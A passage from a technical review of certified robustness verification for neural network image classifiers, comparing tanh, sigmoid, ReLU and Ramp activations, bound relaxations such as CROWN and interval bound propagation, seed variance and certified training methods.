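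The paper's sigmoid network is stronger evidence that the activation doesn't explain the tanh network's small radius. The two networks have the same size and similar accuracy, but the sigmoid network's average certified radius is 0.0212, compared with 0.0118 for the tanh network. A sigmoid network is a tanh network with rescaled weights, and the rescaling leaves the slack unchanged, so a tanh network of this size can also reach 0.0212. The difference must therefore come from the weights.

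The comparison also depends on the norm. The tanh network's certified radius is 46 per cent of the ReLU network's in the ℓ∞ norm, 54 per cent in the ℓ₂ norm and 83 per cent in the ℓ₁ norm.

The number of layers is also in some doubt. The paper's appendix lists the same tanh results for the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms under a 4×1024 network, and gives the 3×1024 tanh network an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0230, close to ReLU's 0.0258. But the running times suggest that the appendix counts one layer too many for these MNIST networks. Its "4×1024" tanh network took about 1.7 seconds per image, close to the 1.3 seconds for the three-layer ReLU network, while the four-layer ReLU network took about 3.6 seconds. The original comparison therefore probably used networks of equal depth.

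To show that tanh has a looser relaxation than another activation, an experiment would have to compare the fraction of the true radius that the method certifies for each. The networks would have to be small enough for splitting and attacks to determine the true radius almost exactly. For each activation, one would train several networks in the same way to the same accuracy, then divide each image's certified radius by its true radius. Consistently lower fractions for tanh would be evidence that its relaxation is looser, regardless of the size of the radii.

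Several networks per activation are necessary because training is partly random. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, and stopped each once it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify each network on 100 images, with a five-minute limit per image. At ε = 0.007 they certified 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was 0.057 points.

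The average share certified falls from 81.6 per cent at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. The spread of 28.9 points therefore equals a difference of only roughly 0.001 in ε, about 14 per cent of the radius. If Zhang and colleagues' networks varied as little, the seed alone would not explain a factor of 2.2. The seed could still easily reverse a comparison between two methods that differ by a few images.

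Le and Cao also split the images into two halves and found that networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of about 0.96. The correlation was much weaker on a second dataset of photographs of the surface of Mars. Choosing the seed that does best on one set of images therefore doesn't reliably give a network that is easier to certify on others.

### Counts that can't be right

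An attack can also expose an unsound verifier, because an image with a correct certificate has no counterexample in the ball. Suppose a verifier certifies c of N images and an attack finds counterexamples for a of the same N images. If all the certificates are correct, c is at most N − a. If c is larger, at least c + a − N certificates are false.

This check casts doubt on the 96 certificates reported for the 9×100 sigmoid network, because an attack by Shi and colleagues at ε = 0.015 found eight counterexamples, which means at most 92 certificates can be valid. It makes sense to check the pixel scaling before blaming the verifier, since ε = 0.015 is a different size of perturbation if one program rescales the inputs first.

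A verifier that certifies 80 images, a count below the limit, may still have certified some of the eight with counterexamples. Comparing the two lists image by image, or attacking every certified image directly, checks the certificates more reliably than comparing counts. A successful attack disproves a certificate, provided that the network as it actually runs gives the wrong answer on that input.

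### Retraining the network to make it easier to certify

When the relaxation limits the radius, changing the network can help more than changing the bounding lines. Such a change can make a tanh neuron easier to enclose by keeping its input interval narrow and close to zero, where the curve is almost a straight line, or by moving the interval into a tail, where the curve is almost constant.

Smaller weights narrow the intervals but usually shrink the margin too. Larger weights in the next layer can compensate for the smaller margin. For a neuron with the interval [−0.25, 0.25], halving the incoming weights and bias and doubling the outgoing weights barely changes the function the network computes, because tanh(y) is close to y near zero. The gap between the sloped lines falls to about an eighth of its original size, but the outgoing weights double, so the neuron's contribution to the loss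 falls to about a quarter. If many neurons change in this way, the network becomes almost linear and can represent fewer functions.

Certified training goes further by including a verifier's bound in the quantity that training minimises. The most common version uses interval bounds, under the name interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes for increasing activations in general, including tanh. The verified loss is the ordinary classification loss calculated from the lower bounds on the margins instead of the actual margins. Training usually minimises

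κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The first version of this method, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it, needed hundreds of passes through the data to raise ε slowly to its final value, because training was otherwise unstable.

Only one of the two ways to make a tanh neuron easier to enclose tightens interval bounds. Halving and doubling the weights as above barely changes the contribution of the horizontal lines, from 0.490 to 0.497, while moving the interval to [2.75, 3.25] reduces it to 0.005. Training a tanh network on interval bounds should therefore push many neurons into the tails, where they pass on only about one per cent of any small change. This prediction follows from the shape of the curve and would need experimental confirmation.

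### When interval bounds beat sloped lines

ReLU networks show a similar effect. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that most neurons of a network trained on interval bounds were "dead", meaning their input stayed at or below zero throughout the ball. In a normally trained network, more than 95 per cent of neurons had intervals containing zero.

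Earlier work had noticed that CROWN often gives very loose bounds on networks trained on interval bounds. Lyu and colleagues traced this to CROWN's default lines, which can overshoot a neuron's range for ReLU as they can for tanh. This training optimises the network for horizontal lines, so there is no reason to expect tight bounds from lines that overshoot them.

The proof that suitable lines are never worse than interval bounds first treats interval bounds as the special case of CROWN in which every line is horizontal. If each new line is at least as close to the curve as the horizontal line it replaces, everywhere on the interval, the final bound is at least as tight. For ReLU, the chord above and the constant zero below meet this condition when the interval contains zero.

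They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8.8/255 and verified at 8/255. Full CROWN needed too much memory, so they used three related methods that need less. CROWN-IBP takes the intervals of the hidden layers from interval bounds and uses sloped lines only for the final bound. Linear bound propagation (LBP) moves forward through the network and keeps two linear functions of the input for each neuron. CROWN-LBP takes the intervals from LBP and computes the final bound by back-substitution.

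| Method | Not certified, default lines | Not certified, suitable lines |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% |

LBP's average lower bound on the margin was about −246,000 with default lines and 2.128 with suitable lines, just above the 2.125 from interval bounds. The improvement over interval bounds is small because a dead neuron has the same two lines under every method. Lyu and colleagues say that the results cover 100 images, but 100 images cannot give a share of 70.10 per cent, so the percentages probably refer to a larger test set.

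Another of their tables compares results from networks with different weights, so it doesn't test the theorem it seems to contradict. For a ReLU network on MNIST, it lists 14.80 per cent of images as uncertified with interval bounds and 16.13 per cent with CROWN-LBP and suitable lines. The first number comes from an earlier paper and the second from a network that Lyu and colleagues retrained.

The proof covers increasing activations in general, including tanh. An upper line that never rises above the horizontal line at tanh(u) must pass through the right end of the curve. The best such line is the chord when it is a valid upper bound and the tangent at u otherwise, as in NeWise. On [−1, 1], this line and the matching lower line leave a gap of 0.683, compared with 1.523 for horizontal lines and 0.109 for CROWN's lines. The guarantee therefore excludes lines that are often much better on an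 ordinary network. A verifier can keep the guarantee and still benefit from those lines by computing the margin bound with each choice and using the higher result.

### What retraining costs

Certified training can greatly reduce the undecided zone. Lyu and colleagues report the following results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on interval bounds. "Ramp" is an activation they designed that rises like ReLU but flattens again at a trainable point. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

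| ε | Activation | Wrong without perturbation | Attack succeeds | Not certified by interval bounds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | ReLU | 39.2% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.8% |
| 2/255 | Ramp | 34.2% | 42.7% | 47.8% | 5.1% |
| 8/255 | ReLU | 58.4% | 68.7% | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| 8/255 | Ramp | 55.3% | 60.4% | 67.3% | 6.9% |

On the retrained networks, even horizontal lines leave only 2 to 7 per cent of the images undecided. On the ordinary tanh networks that Shi and colleagues tested on MNIST, the best method left 19 to 37 per cent undecided, at a much smaller ε. Better lines would certify few more images on the retrained networks, because most of the uncertified images have a known counterexample or are misclassified even without a perturbation.

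Certified training generally lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. At ε = 8/255, all four networks that use ReLU or Ramp and were trained with either interval bounds or CROWN-IBP misclassify more than half of the unperturbed images. Kaulen and colleagues confirm that networks from certified training are generally far less accurate on such inputs than conventionally trained ones. A larger certified radius after retraining is therefore hard to judge without the accuracy on unperturbed inputs before and after.

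Newer methods try to reduce this drawback by using attacks during training. SABR uses PGD to find a difficult point and computes interval bounds only on a small box around it. MTL-IBP adds the loss at the attacked input to the verified loss, with adjustable weights. SABR's training bound doesn't cover the whole ball, but the final certificates are still sound because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

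Kaulen and colleagues tuned these methods automatically and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. SABR was generally better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. They found less progress in recent years than earlier papers had claimed, especially at larger radii. Many published settings were also poorly tuned, so comparing one network per method can reflect the tuning more than the method.

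Most of this evidence comes from ReLU networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explicitly assumes ReLU, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), which penalizes the interval widths during training, also uses ReLU networks. Experiments on certified training with smooth activations remain scarce. For verification, CROWN handled tanh in 2018, so *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, makes too strong a claim when it states that only recent work extended such bounds to activations beyond ReLU.

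Lyu and colleagues' Ramp is the closest of these activations to tanh because it also has two flat regions. In their trained networks, many neurons settled in the upper region, where the output is not zero. They suggest that this lets the network represent more functions than one with mostly dead neurons, and tanh might benefit in the same way. However, Ramp is exactly linear between its bends, and training can move the upper bend, so its results don't predict how much accuracy a tanh network would lose.

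Shi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 tanh networks adversarially, so these networks don't show whether the network or the relaxation limits the radius either. Adversarial training minimises the loss at inputs found by PGD and doesn't use a verifier's bound, so it can increase the true radius without making the relaxation tighter.
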